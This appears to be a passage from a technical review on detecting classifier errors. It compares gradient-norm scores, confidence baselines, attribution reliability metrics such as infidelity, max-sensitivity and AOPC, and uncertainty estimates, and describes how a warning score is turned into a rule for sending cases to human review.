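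*On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021) introduced GradNorm, which needs no trained detector. GradNorm is the L1 norm of the last layer's weight gradient, computed with a uniform target that gives each of the $C$ classes a probability of $1/C$. Huang and colleagues tested it on a network trained on ImageNet, with unfamiliar images of plants and animals, scenes, places and textures. Its average AUROC was 0.863, compared with 0.793 for the top probability and 0.827 for the energy score, which combines all the logits into one number. Using the gradients of every layer lowered GradNorm's AUROC to 0.811.

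### Why GradNorm and GraN point in opposite directions

In GraN, a large gradient is a warning. In GradNorm, a large gradient indicates a familiar input. The difference comes from the target, and the last-layer formula shows how. With a uniform target, the sum over classes is $\sum_k |p_k - 1/C|$, which equals $2(p_{\max} - 1/C)$ if only the top class has a probability above $1/C$. With ten classes and the remaining probability divided evenly, the two sums are:

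| Top probability | Target: predicted class | Target: uniform |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.78 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.10 | 1.80 | 0 |

Both columns here depend only on confidence, and they rank predictions in exactly opposite orders because a confident prediction is close to the predicted-class target and far from the uniform one.

The factor $\lVert h\rVert_1$ makes the uniform target better for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Huang and colleagues found that familiar images tended to have larger features as well as more confident predictions. Suppose a familiar image has a feature norm of 100 and a top probability of 0.9, while an unfamiliar one has 60 and 0.6. With a uniform target, the gradient norms are 160 and 60, and the difference in feature norms widens the gap. With the predicted class as the target, the gradient norms are 20 and 48, and the difference in feature norms narrows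 the gap. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' test of the predicted-class target, in which the gradient norms of familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped heavily.

GradNorm's experiments did not test whether misclassified images have smaller features than correctly classified images from the same population, which is the comparison that matters for finding errors. *Gradient Short-Circuit* (2025) nevertheless cites those experiments as evidence that the score detects misclassifications.

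Even for unfamiliar inputs, the gradients may be unnecessary. *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (Igoe, Chung and colleagues, 2022) compared gradient scores with simpler ones that use only the features and class probabilities. Across six pairs of small image datasets, the best gradient score averaged an AUROC of 0.926, and the best score computed from the probabilities alone averaged 0.935. On ImageNet, multiplying the energy score by the feature norm gave 0.879, compared with 0.864 for GradNorm in the paper's replication.

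Igoe and colleagues also tested the idea that gradients reveal when a network would have to learn new features. If so, the gradients of all layers should be more informative than those of the last layer alone, because the earlier layers extract the features. A score they designed for this test reached 0.925 with the last layer's gradients but only 0.787 with those of the whole network. They conclude that GradNorm works because it combines feature size with the output probabilities, which are both available without computing a gradient.

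### Confidence as a baseline in 2025 and 2026

Few methods find errors better than plain confidence when only a single model is used. The clearest recent evidence is a benchmark by Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) in *probly*, a software package for estimating uncertainty. They used a standard ImageNet network, rejected its most uncertain predictions first, and measured accuracy on the rest as the share of rejected predictions grew. The area under the resulting curve is larger when a method ranks errors well and when it makes fewer of them.

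The single-model baseline was highly competitive at detecting errors. Among the methods that beat it, how the researchers built the underlying ensemble (a set of models whose predictions are averaged) seemed to matter more than how the method represented uncertainty. Evidential networks, which estimate in one pass how much evidence there is for each class, consistently did worse than the baseline. On unfamiliar inputs, however, several methods, including ensembles, clearly outperformed the single model. A method's performance on unfamiliar images therefore doesn't reliably predict how well it detects errors.

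Gradient norms have also received little attention in recent overviews. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) lists about 40 methods from 1992 to 2025, none of which is a gradient-norm detector. This is partly because the survey focuses on ensembles and approximate Bayesian methods. Among low-compute single-pass methods, those that measure how far an input's features are from the training data get the survey's top ratings for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

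The pattern is similar for medical images. In *Generalisation effects of predictive uncertainty estimation in deep learning for digital pathology*, an ensemble detected wrong tumour predictions with an AUROC of 0.818, compared with 0.798 for a single model's confidence. Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network repeatedly with random parts switched off, reached only 0.626. All three did slightly worse on a second dataset with different images, at 0.791, 0.779 and 0.622. The ensemble needed several models to gain 0.02 or less over a single model's confidence.

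*CUPID* (2026), an add-on for a single model, estimates uncertainty due to noisy data separately from uncertainty due to the model's limited knowledge. Its estimate of the second kind detected misclassified skin lesions with an AUROC of 0.855, the best result among the uncertainty methods compared. The kind of uncertainty that mattered most differed between skin lesion and glaucoma images, so a hospital would have to check which estimate works on its own data.

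Error detectors that combine many signals often rely mostly on confidence. *Multimodal behavioral phenotyping for depressive-spectrum classification and severity estimation* trained a second classifier to detect errors from prediction entropy, calibrated confidence, missing data and other features of the model. This classifier separated correct from incorrect predictions with AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.83 in two versions of the task, and entropy and confidence were its most important inputs.

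A second signal could still help catch errors that confidence misses. *From Classification to Clinical Trust* examined a classifier that identified brain tumours in MRI scans and made 19 errors in 450 predictions. Its confidence was above 0.9 for 15 of those errors. Sending every prediction with a confidence of 0.9 or less to a doctor would mean reviewing 15 cases and catching only 4 errors. This fixed threshold would miss the other 15 errors, although their confidence might still be lower than that of most correct predictions, since 435 of the 450 predictions were above 0.9.

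### Input gradients and attributions as warnings

Far fewer experiments use the size of input gradients or attributions, and most of those don't measure failure detection. Novak and colleagues, for example, compared input gradients with the loss but not with confidence.

*Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (2024) searched for wrong labels in training data by measuring how much each example's input gradients vary. For linear models, whose logit gradient is the same for every example, the study used the probability gradient instead and got a useful ranking. But that gradient differs between examples only because their predicted probabilities differ, so those probabilities may explain why the ranking was useful.

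*Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM* (2025) found that, for two language models, average attribution scores on a legal dataset differed clearly between correct and incorrect answers. This difference in averages does not show how well the scores rank individual answers. If the attributions are complete, their sum follows the model's output, so some of the difference could come from the model's confidence.

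In the closest thing to a direct test, Tran, Sander and colleagues (2025) classified internet traffic as harmless or as one of several types of attack (*Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence for Robust Network Intrusion Detection*). A neural network compressed each data packet into a short list of features, and XGBoost, a model made of many decision trees, classified it. They then trained a second model to predict whether XGBoost was right. One version received XGBoost's input features and class probabilities, and another received the input features and SHAP values.

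On both datasets, second models of this kind consistently outperformed scores computed directly from the class probabilities, such as the gap between the two highest. One of those second models received class probabilities instead of SHAP values, so attributions alone can't explain the advantage.

This result is little evidence about sensitivity, because SHAP values measure contribution and a decision tree's output is constant between its thresholds, so its gradient with respect to the inputs is zero almost everywhere. The SHAP values may also have given the second model XGBoost's confidence in another form, since they sum to the model's output minus a baseline. Tran and colleagues did not test rescaled SHAP values, which would have shown whether their size mattered.

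### The missing comparison of raw and rescaled attributions

No published study in any field appears to have compared how well an error detector works with raw attributions and with per-instance-normalised attributions from the same models. Attribution benchmarks don't make this comparison either. Nishankar and colleagues, for instance, rescale every map before computing any of their measures.

A simple version of the experiment would be misleading. Raw SHAP or Integrated Gradients scores sum to the logit minus a constant, so a detector that receives them can work out the model's confidence, while one that receives the rescaled scores cannot. The raw scores could win for that reason alone. A fair test has to give every detector the confidence and then vary what else it receives:

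| Detector's inputs | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Confidence | Baseline |
| Confidence and attribution magnitude | Does the size help on its own? |
| Confidence and rescaled attribution | Does the pattern help? |
| Confidence, rescaled attribution and attribution magnitude | Does the size add anything to the pattern? |

The last detector has all the information in the raw attribution, because multiplying the rescaled scores by the magnitude recovers it. Its advantage over the detector without the magnitude shows how much the information lost in rescaling helps detect errors. Supplying the magnitude as a separate number is also fairer than supplying the raw scores, since a simple detector such as logistic regression can't compute the magnitude from them.

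For a model with logit $z$, even a detector with three coefficients would be informative:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{correct})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\log|z| + \beta_2\log\lVert\nabla z\rVert.$$

If $\beta_2$ is zero, the gradient norm adds nothing. If $\beta_2 = -\beta_1$, the detector ranks predictions by $|z|/\lVert\nabla z\rVert$, the estimated distance to the decision boundary. With more than two classes, the difference between the top two logits can replace $z$.

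A positive result would need two further checks. The first is to test whether the magnitude still detects errors among predictions with nearly equal confidence. In *Conditional Uncertainty-Aware Political Deepfake Detection with Stochastic Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026), an uncertainty score had an overall AUROC of 1.0000 for one network, but that figure mostly reflected low-confidence predictions, which are both more uncertain and more often wrong. Testing within narrow bands of confidence removes this effect. The second check is to shuffle the magnitudes among cases in the same band and refit the detector. If the improvement remains after shuffling, it doesn't come from the sensitivity of individual cases.

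The researchers should fit the detectors on labelled cases that the model did not train on, because a network may make almost no errors on its own training data. Suitable data would include scans from the hospital that supplied the training images and from a new hospital, as well as loan applications with standardised features. Tree-based credit models have gradients of zero almost everywhere, so the researchers would have to measure how much the output changes after small, realistic changes to each feature instead.

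The test also needs many errors. With 200 wrong and 2,000 correct predictions and an AUROC near 0.75, the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.02, which is large enough to hide a modest improvement. With 2,000 wrong and 20,000 correct predictions, it falls to about 0.006. Comparing the detectors on the same cases reduces the uncertainty about their difference. Repeating the experiment with several separately trained networks would show whether the result depends on one training run.

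## Do measures of attribution reliability agree, and do they flag wrong predictions?

Measures of attribution reliability often disagree, and there is little evidence that they flag wrong predictions. They assess how well an attribution describes the model, and an attribution can accurately describe how the model reached a wrong prediction. For example, the gradient of a linear model with logit $z = 3x_1 + x_2$ is (3, 1). It exactly predicts the effect of any input change on the logit (it is faithful) and is the same at every input (it is stable). Every prediction therefore gets the same perfect score, even if half of them are wrong, so the failure-detection AUROC is 0.5.

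In more complex models, unreliable attributions and wrong predictions could still have a common cause, such as a lack of training data in some region of the input space. This has to be tested empirically, and the result may depend on how we measure reliability.

### Infidelity

Yeh and colleagues measure faithfulness by checking whether an attribution predicts how the output changes. Let $\Phi(x)$ be the attribution and $I$ a random change that we subtract from the input. The infidelity is

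$$\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi, f, x) = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top\Phi(x) - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big].$$

The first term is the drop in output that the attribution predicts, and the second is the actual drop. Lower is better.

Infidelity depends heavily on the size of the changes to the input. For the function $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$, with the input at 1 and the baseline at 0, the gradient is 0.034 and the Integrated Gradients score is 0.993. If the input moves all the way to the baseline ($I = 1$), the infidelity is 0 for Integrated Gradients and 0.92 for the gradient. If $I = 0.01$, the output barely changes. The gradient predicts this change almost exactly, while Integrated Gradients predicts a drop about 29 times too large. Yeh and colleagues prove a general version of this result. As changes to single features get smaller, the attribution with the lowest infidelity approaches the gradient,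 while for one fixed step to the baseline, the best attributions are those that satisfy completeness once multiplied by the step. Two researchers who measure infidelity with changes of different sizes can therefore reach opposite conclusions about which method is more faithful.

Infidelity also depends on attribution magnitude, unlike most of the measures below. For the linear model above and a change of (0.1, 0.1), the output drops by 0.4, which the gradient (3, 1) predicts exactly. After rescaling to (0.75, 0.25), the predicted drop is 0.1 and the squared error is 0.09. We can correct for this by first multiplying each attribution by the number that makes it fit best, which is

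$$\beta = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[I^\top\Phi\,(f(x)-f(x-I))\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(I^\top\Phi)^2\big]}$$

and equals 4 here. But fitting $\beta$ separately for every input is itself a per-instance normalisation, and the corrected infidelity only evaluates the pattern.

### Max-sensitivity

Max-sensitivity, the measure of explanation instability mentioned earlier, has this formula for a radius $r$:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(\Phi, f, x, r) = \max_{\lVert y - x\rVert \le r}\ \lVert\Phi(y) - \Phi(x)\rVert.$$

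In practice, researchers estimate max-sensitivity by trying random nearby inputs and taking the largest change they find in the attribution. An attribution method that returns the same vector for every input scores a perfect zero, so low max-sensitivity is useful only if the attribution is also faithful. Yeh and colleagues found that averaging attributions over nearby inputs improved both measures in most cases.

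For gradient saliency, as noted earlier, instability depends on the model's curvature and not on its slope. For complete attributions, it depends on the slope too, because with a fixed baseline the scores at $x$ and at $y$ both sum to the output minus the same constant:

$$|f(y) - f(x)| = \Big|\sum_i \big(\Phi_i(y) - \Phi_i(x)\big)\Big| \le \sqrt{d}\,\lVert\Phi(y) - \Phi(x)\rVert_2.$$

If the output changes a lot near $x$, a complete attribution must change too. The two inputs from earlier have equal confidence and the same gradient direction, but their gradient norms are 3.2 and 32. Over a distance of 0.1, their logits can change by about 0.32 and 3.2. With two features, the max-sensitivity of any complete attribution is therefore at least 0.22 for the first input and 2.2 for the second. The raw max-sensitivity of a complete attribution method thus partly measures the model's sensitivity.

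Researchers often scale each attribution map to unit norm before computing max-sensitivity, so that methods with large scores do not look unstable just because of their scale. This scaling removes the connection between max-sensitivity and the model's slope. With a single feature, every non-zero attribution becomes +1 or −1, so max-sensitivity is zero unless the sign flips, however steep the model is.

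Scaling attributions to unit norm can also make small changes look large. Suppose a tiny change to the input turns the attribution from (0.01, 0) into (0, 0.01). The raw change is 0.014, but after normalisation it is 1.41, out of a possible 2. An input for which the model hardly reacts to any feature can therefore get one of the worst stability scores.

### Deletion tests

Deletion tests measure faithfulness by removing features in order of attribution. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, define two versions:

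$$\mathrm{Del}_{\mathrm{MoRF}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L} f\big(x \text{ without its } k \text{ highest-scoring features}\big),$$

$$\mathrm{Del}_{\mathrm{LeRF}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L} f\big(x \text{ without its } k \text{ lowest-scoring features}\big).$$

A good attribution gives a low value for the first and a high value for the second. For images, "without" means replacing pixels with a neutral value. Gevaert and colleagues replace at most 15% of the pixels, because a heavily masked image no longer resembles the network's training images.

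Text researchers usually report the average drop from the original output instead, known as the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). It is called comprehensiveness if the highest-scoring features are removed first and sufficiency if the lowest-scoring ones are. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good.

Rescaling the attribution does not change these order-based scores, but they do depend on the scale of the model's response. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) searched for the best ordering of the features in each input and found that the highest achievable score on the same dataset averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 is therefore close to the maximum for the first model but far below it for the second.

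They illustrate the problem with two linear models of four features, all equal to 1. The weights are (0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4) in the first model and (0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2) in the second. Both models output 1, and their weights are the true attributions. Removing the first model's features from largest weight to smallest lowers the output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, so its comprehensiveness, the average drop, is 0.75. For the second model, the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1 and 1, which average 0.9. The second model scores better for an equally correct attribution because it relies on fewer features.

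Their solution, Normalized AOPC, puts the score on a scale between the lowest and highest values that any ordering could achieve for that model and input:

$$\mathrm{NAOPC} = \frac{\mathrm{AOPC} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{highest}} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}.$$

The limits are 0.5 and 0.75 for the first model and 0.35 and 0.9 for the second, so both true attributions now score 1. An AOPC of 0.7 becomes 0.8 for the first model and 0.64 for the second. Trying every ordering is only feasible for short inputs, since 12 words already have 479 million orderings. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use a search that keeps only the most promising partial orderings. They found that normalising can change which model appears to have the most faithful attributions, and they identified eleven studies at leading venues that had compared models without it.

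This correction makes sense for judging explanations, but it discards information that could help find errors. If $f$ is the probability of the predicted class, removing features can lower it by at most its current value, so a prediction with 55% confidence cannot have an AOPC above 0.55. Low raw comprehensiveness may therefore just indicate low confidence, and low Normalized AOPC is better evidence that the attribution is poor.

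### Measuring stability only where the predicted class is unchanged

If a small change to the input flips the prediction from "cat" to "dog", the attribution should change, because it now explains a different output. Counting this as instability penalizes the attribution method for a change in the model's prediction. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) therefore compares attributions only when the predicted class stays the same, and separately reports the share of image pairs that pass this filter.

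The researchers rotated, shifted, brightened, compressed or added noise to about 70,000 images and ran four networks on them. On ImageNet, the predicted class stayed the same for an average of 63.3% of the pairs of original and altered images, so an unfiltered stability score would have compared explanations of different classes for more than a third of the pairs. The share was 28.9% on COCO (photos of everyday scenes) and 11.5% on CIFAR-10, but the networks had not been fine-tuned on either dataset, so these two figures are weak evidence about properly trained models.

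Requiring the predicted class to stay the same is still a loose criterion. A prediction whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.51 passes the filter, yet by the inequality above, a complete attribution must then change substantially. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) propose also requiring the logit of the predicted class to stay within a chosen distance $\delta$ of its original value. Ordinary noise can violate even the looser criterion. When they added random values between −0.05 and 0.05 to the pixels of one image, the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies, and widening the range to ±0.06 raised this to 85%. To get enough valid comparisons, they trained a generative network for each image to produce similar images with similar logits.

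Both proposals measure explanation instability better, but they also make the resulting measure less likely to find errors. The filter removes pairs in which a small disturbance changed the model's decision, and under the noise assumptions discussed earlier, those predictions are the most likely to be wrong. For failure detection, the share of altered copies that keep their class could be a more useful score than the stability of the remaining attributions.

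### Where the measures disagree

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar compare the remaining pairs of maps in three ways. Structural similarity compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches of the two maps. Rank correlation compares the order of all the scores. Top-100 overlap is the number of scores in the top 100 of both maps, divided by the number in the top 100 of at least one. On ImageNet, the averages were:

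| Method | Structural similarity | Rank correlation | Top-100 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.93 | 0.314 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.706 | 0.21 | 0.060 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.14 | 0.037 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.16 | 0.072 |

(The paper reports rank correlations on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means no relationship. The table converts them back to the usual scale from −1 to 1.)

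Grad-CAM ranks first on all three measures, probably because its coarse grid smooths out small changes. The order of the other methods depends on the measure. LIME has by far the lowest structural similarity, but slightly more top-100 overlap than Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients looks fairly stable by structural similarity, but its rank correlation is weak and only about 11 of its top 100 scores stay in the top 100.

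Some of the measured instability may come from the test itself. When an image rotates by 15 degrees, an attribution that correctly follows the object rotates too, and a pixel-by-pixel comparison of the two maps counts this as instability. All three measures also ignore attribution magnitude, because structural similarity uses min–max scaled maps and the other two depend only on the order of the attribution values.

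Gevaert and colleagues found similar disagreement in a wider comparison on eight image datasets. Different metrics appeared to measure different properties of an attribution, and results on one dataset did not necessarily hold on another. The earlier work they extended had found that implementation details, such as whether masked pixels become black or random, strongly affect deletion scores.

Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, reached a related conclusion about uncertainty attributions, which describe each feature's contribution to the model's uncertainty rather than to its prediction. They applied eight metrics to tabular and image data. Most metrics ranked the methods consistently across samples, but agreement between methods was low, and they concluded that no single metric is sufficient.

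The uncertainty attributions in that study also depend on attribution magnitude. They are the variance of each feature's attribution score across several versions of a model. Suppose two versions give attributions of (1, 1) and (3, 3). The versions agree on the pattern but not on how strongly it supports the class, and the variance correctly reflects that disagreement. Rescaling turns both attributions into (0.5, 0.5), which reduces the variance to zero.

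These evaluations mostly rank attribution methods against each other, but a warning score has to rank predictions, with the model and the attribution method fixed. Two measures could agree on whether LIME is better than SHAP and flag different predictions, or disagree and flag the same ones, so we need tests that compare the scores with the model's mistakes.

### Attribution-based confidence

One score does use attributions directly to estimate whether a prediction is trustworthy. In 2019, Jha, Raj and colleagues, in *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks*, proposed to change the features that matter most to a prediction and see whether the prediction survives. With a baseline of zero, the algorithm is:

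1. Compute the predicted class and the attribution $A_1, \dots, A_d$ for input $x$.
2. Divide each score by the feature's value and turn the results into probabilities:
$$P_j = \frac{|A_j/x_j|}{\sum_k |A_k/x_k|}.$$
3. Generate $S$ altered copies of the input, setting feature $j$ to its baseline value with probability $P_j$.
4. Run the model on all the copies.
5. Return the share of copies for which the predicted class is unchanged.

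Jha and colleagues divide by the feature's value to approximate sensitivity, an approximation that, as explained earlier, can be poor if the model is strongly curved between the baseline and the input. (The division is undefined for features that equal zero, such as black pixels.)

Suppose two models each have three features, all equal to 1. The first has the logit $4x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 3$ and the second $2x_1 + 2x_2 + 2x_3 - 3$. Both logits are 3, so both models are 95% confident. For simplicity, suppose each copy changes exactly one feature. In the first model, the probabilities of changing each feature are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Setting $x_1$ to zero gives a logit of −1 and flips the prediction, but changing either of the other features does not, so the attribution-based confidence is 1/3. In the second model, no single change flips the prediction, so the score is 1.

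The attributions' overall size cancels in step 2, so multiplying both logits by ten would make the models far more confident without changing these scores. The scale of the model's response still matters in step 4, because whether a change flips the prediction depends on how far the logit falls relative to its initial value. The method uses the attribution's pattern to choose where to test the model, then measures fragility directly from the model's response.

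The example also shows a weakness, since a diagnosis that properly depends on one decisive laboratory result would get a low score, just like a prediction that depends on one misleading pixel. As written, the algorithm also makes very small changes, because the probabilities sum to 1 and so, if each feature changes independently, a copy has one altered feature on average. The example images in the paper mask far more, up to the top 4% of the attribution, so anyone using the method has to decide how much to change.

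Jha and colleagues designed the score to detect wrong predictions, but their experiments mainly test whether it detects unfamiliar or manipulated images. For a network trained on MNIST digits, 70% of digits had a score above 0.85, compared with 19% of clothing images and 26% of letter images. Most ImageNet images altered by several kinds of attack also had low scores. These results resemble those of the gradient-norm detectors for unfamiliar inputs and are limited in the same way as evidence about ordinary mistakes.

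Jha and colleagues came closest to testing ordinary mistakes when they rotated the digits by up to 50 degrees. As the angle increased, accuracy and the average score both fell. The score can therefore track accuracy across groups of images, but it could still rank the images within each group badly. At a threshold of 0.85, the method would flag 30% of unrotated digits. MNIST networks usually misclassify only a few percent at most, so the large majority of those warnings would be false alarms. Jha and colleagues do not report a failure-detection AUROC for ordinary errors.

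### Epistemic uncertainty and poor explanations

Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that comes from a model's limited knowledge. Researchers often estimate it by measuring how much the predicted probabilities vary across an ensemble or across runs of Monte Carlo dropout. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne, 2026) tested whether this uncertainty can predict which explanations will be poor before anyone computes them. The tests covered four tabular datasets, five types of model (logistic regression, random forest, a small neural network and two kinds of boosted trees) and four attribution methods.

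In their first analysis, they added increasing amounts of noise to the inputs and correlated average uncertainty with average attribution stability across noise levels. The correlations were strongly negative in nearly all settings. On images of tomato leaves, with seven noise levels, the rank correlation was exactly −1. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because more noise tends to raise uncertainty and disturb attributions even if the two are otherwise unrelated. Any two averages will have a rank correlation of 1 or −1 if each only rises or only falls as noise increases.

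The second analysis avoids this problem by comparing individual cases at the same noise level. Mikriukov and colleagues sorted a random forest's test cases by uncertainty and drew 50 from the lowest, middle and highest thirds. On all three datasets large enough for the test, SHAP attributions were most stable for the low-uncertainty cases, slightly less stable for the middle cases and much less stable for the high-uncertainty cases.

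They also tested what happens if a system withholds explanations for the most uncertain half of the cases. They counted an explanation as stable if its feature ranking on the noisy input had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of at least 0.7 with the ranking on the clean input:

| Dataset | Stable, all explanations | Stable, less uncertain half |
|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 64% | 73.5% |
| Dry beans | 81% | 99.6% |
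| Rice | 88% | 100% |

(The middle column is derived from the precision and recall that the paper reports.) Uncertainty is an excellent filter on two datasets and a modest one on the third. For a neural network explained with LIME, filtering by uncertainty did not help on the wine data. Removing the most uncertain 70% of cases slightly lowered average stability, from 0.747 to 0.722.

The evidence on faithfulness is less convincing. Mikriukov and colleagues removed the features with the highest SHAP scores and measured how far the model's log-odds moved. The log-odds moved much further for low-uncertainty cases, which they interpret as a sign of more faithful attributions. But low-uncertainty predictions tend to be confident, so their log-odds start further from zero and can move more. If one prediction has log-odds of 5 and another has 0.2, removing all the evidence moves the first by 5 and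 the second by 0.2, even if both attributions are perfect. Edin and colleagues found the same problem in AOPC. Dividing each change by the largest change possible for that case would help to separate the effect of faithfulness from the effect of confidence.

Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, likewise recommend withholding explanations when epistemic uncertainty is high. They also found that SHAP attributions were less stable when aleatoric uncertainty was high, which happens when classes overlap so much that even a model with plenty of data would be unsure. They measured instability as the largest change in the raw attribution per unit change in the input. If the SHAP values explain a probability, part of this finding follows from completeness, because probabilities change fastest near 0.5.

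Both studies predict poor explanations, but neither tests whether unstable attributions detect wrong predictions. Their results suggest that instability could still correlate with errors, because uncertain predictions are more often wrong and also tend to have unstable attributions. In that case, instability might add nothing to the uncertainty estimate, which usually takes less compute. As with attribution magnitude, a fair test would compare cases with similar uncertainty.

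### Stability of correct and wrong predictions on tabular data

In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) compared attributions for correct and wrong predictions. They trained a logistic regression, a random forest and an XGBoost model on each of 32 datasets. They selected up to five cases per class that all three models got right and up to five that all three got wrong. For each case, they computed attributions with LIME, Kernel SHAP (which estimates Shapley values by sampling) and feature ablation (which replaces one feature at a time with its average and records the change in output).

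They report results separately for ten ranges of model performance. Averaging those ten means gives:

| | Faithfulness, correct | Faithfulness, wrong | Average sensitivity, correct | Average sensitivity, wrong | Max-sensitivity, correct | Max-sensitivity, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.42 | 0.40 | 1.17 | 1.14 | 2.06 | 1.91 |
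| Feature ablation | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 1.99 | 2.24 |

Faithfulness here is the correlation between the scores and the effects of changing the features, so higher is better. Average sensitivity is the mean change in the attribution over 20 nearby inputs, and max-sensitivity is the largest such change.

Instability was not a good warning of wrong predictions, because their sensitivities were not clearly higher than those of correct ones. Kernel SHAP attributions were slightly more stable for wrong predictions than for correct ones, by both measures. Feature ablation had a higher max-sensitivity for wrong predictions only because of one performance range, which contained a single extreme value of 72.6. Without that range, the averages were 1.55 for correct predictions and 1.07 for wrong ones. LIME's faithfulness was somewhat lower for wrong predictions, but it also varied more than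 the faithfulness of the other two methods.

This isn't a final answer because similar averages can hide differences between individual cases, and Pereira and colleagues don't report an AUROC. Some of the sensitivity figures are also hard to reconcile. For LIME on the best-performing models, the mean max-sensitivity (0.344) is lower than the mean average sensitivity (0.374), which is impossible if both come from the same attributions on the same scale.

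The selection of errors also matters, because the study includes only cases that three quite different models all get wrong. These cases may have wrong labels or lack the information needed to classify them. As discussed earlier, such a case can lie in a flat region where the model is confidently wrong, and we wouldn't expect its attribution to be unstable. The excluded errors that only one of the models makes may be more fragile. For the errors the study does include, stability and faithfulness seem to be poor indicators of wrong predictions.

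### Agreement between models

Another approach is to compare attributions across models instead of across nearby inputs. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, defines a reliability score for an input on which $k$ models make the same prediction:

$$R(x) = \frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\rho\big(\Phi_i(x), \Phi_j(x)\big),$$

where $\rho$ is the rank correlation between the SHAP values of two models. For example, suppose three models rank four features as (1, 2, 3, 4), (2, 1, 3, 4) and (3, 1, 2, 4). The three pairwise correlations are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.8, so $R$ is 0.67. Thackshanaramana suggests that a score above 0.7 means the explanation is probably stable across types of model, and that with a score below 0.5, nobody should present one model's explanation as definitive.

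The experiments covered 24 datasets, with four tree-based models and one logistic regression on each. To test $R$, Thackshanaramana computed it from four of the five models and checked whether the fifth model's explanation agreed with theirs. The explanations agreed for 89.2% of inputs with $R$ above 0.7 and 34.1% of inputs with $R$ below 0.5. The thresholds come from the same datasets as the test, so performance on new data could be worse. $R$ also depends on which models are included. Pairs of tree models had an average rank correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.42 for a tree model and a logistic regression. Replacing the logistic regression with another tree model would therefore raise $R$ for most inputs without making any explanation more accurate.

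This test checks whether explanations agree. In one of the paper's examples, XGBoost and logistic regression both rate a defendant as likely to reoffend, but XGBoost attributes this mainly to prior convictions and logistic regression mainly to age. The disagreement shows that the choice of model affects the explanation, but we can't use it to judge whether the shared prediction is correct.

$R$ is undefined when the models disagree, which also excludes many of the errors. The five models made the same prediction on 68.3% of test cases on average. In each of the other 31.7%, at least one model must be wrong, because there are only two classes. Where the models agree, they are either all right or all wrong, as in the study by Pereira and colleagues. Thackshanaramana doesn't report whether $R$ is lower when they are all wrong, though this would be easy to check with the same data. Even if it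 is lower, $R$ would need to be compared with confidence, because the paper describes disagreement between explanations as concentrated near the decision boundary, where confidence is already low.

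## How is a warning score turned into a rule for human review?

A developer turns a warning score into a review rule by estimating how likely each prediction is to be wrong and sending the most doubtful ones to a person (triage). The benefit depends on how well the score ranks predictions and what reviewers do with the cases they receive. Experiments show that reviewers often fail to correct a wrong prediction, especially if they see it before making up their own minds.

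### The procedure

With sensitivity included, the procedure has five steps:

1. Standardise the features using means and standard deviations from the training data, so that the gradient norm does not depend on units.
2. Compute confidence and the gradient norm for every case, before any per-instance normalisation.
3. Fit a small error model to these two numbers, such as the three-coefficient logistic regression described earlier, using labelled cases that the classifier did not train on.
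4. Choose a threshold based on review capacity or costs.
5. Test the rule on fresh labelled cases against a rule that uses confidence alone and sends the same number of cases to review.

Suppose step 3 produces the error model

$$\log\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{correct})} = -1 - \log|z| + 0.5\log\lVert\nabla z\rVert.$$

Of the two earlier predictions with a logit of 2, the one with a gradient norm of 1 then has a 16% chance of being wrong and the one with a gradient norm of 8 has a 34% chance, although the classifier is 88% confident in both.

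The fresh cases in step 5 should come from the place where the rule will be used, because an error model fitted at one hospital can fail at another.

### Setting the threshold

If staff time is the limit and cases arrive in batches, staff don't need a fixed threshold. They can sort each batch by estimated chance of error and review from the highest down until they run out of time.

If cases arrive one at a time, the developer has to set the threshold using past cases, so the number sent to review will differ somewhat from the plan. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) gives the typical deviation in the share of accepted cases as about $\sqrt{c(1-c)/m}$, where $c$ is the intended share and $m$ is the number of past cases. With $c = 0.8$ and $m = 500$, this is 1.8 percentage points, so a rule meant to send 200 of every 1,000 cases to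 review could easily send 180 or 220.

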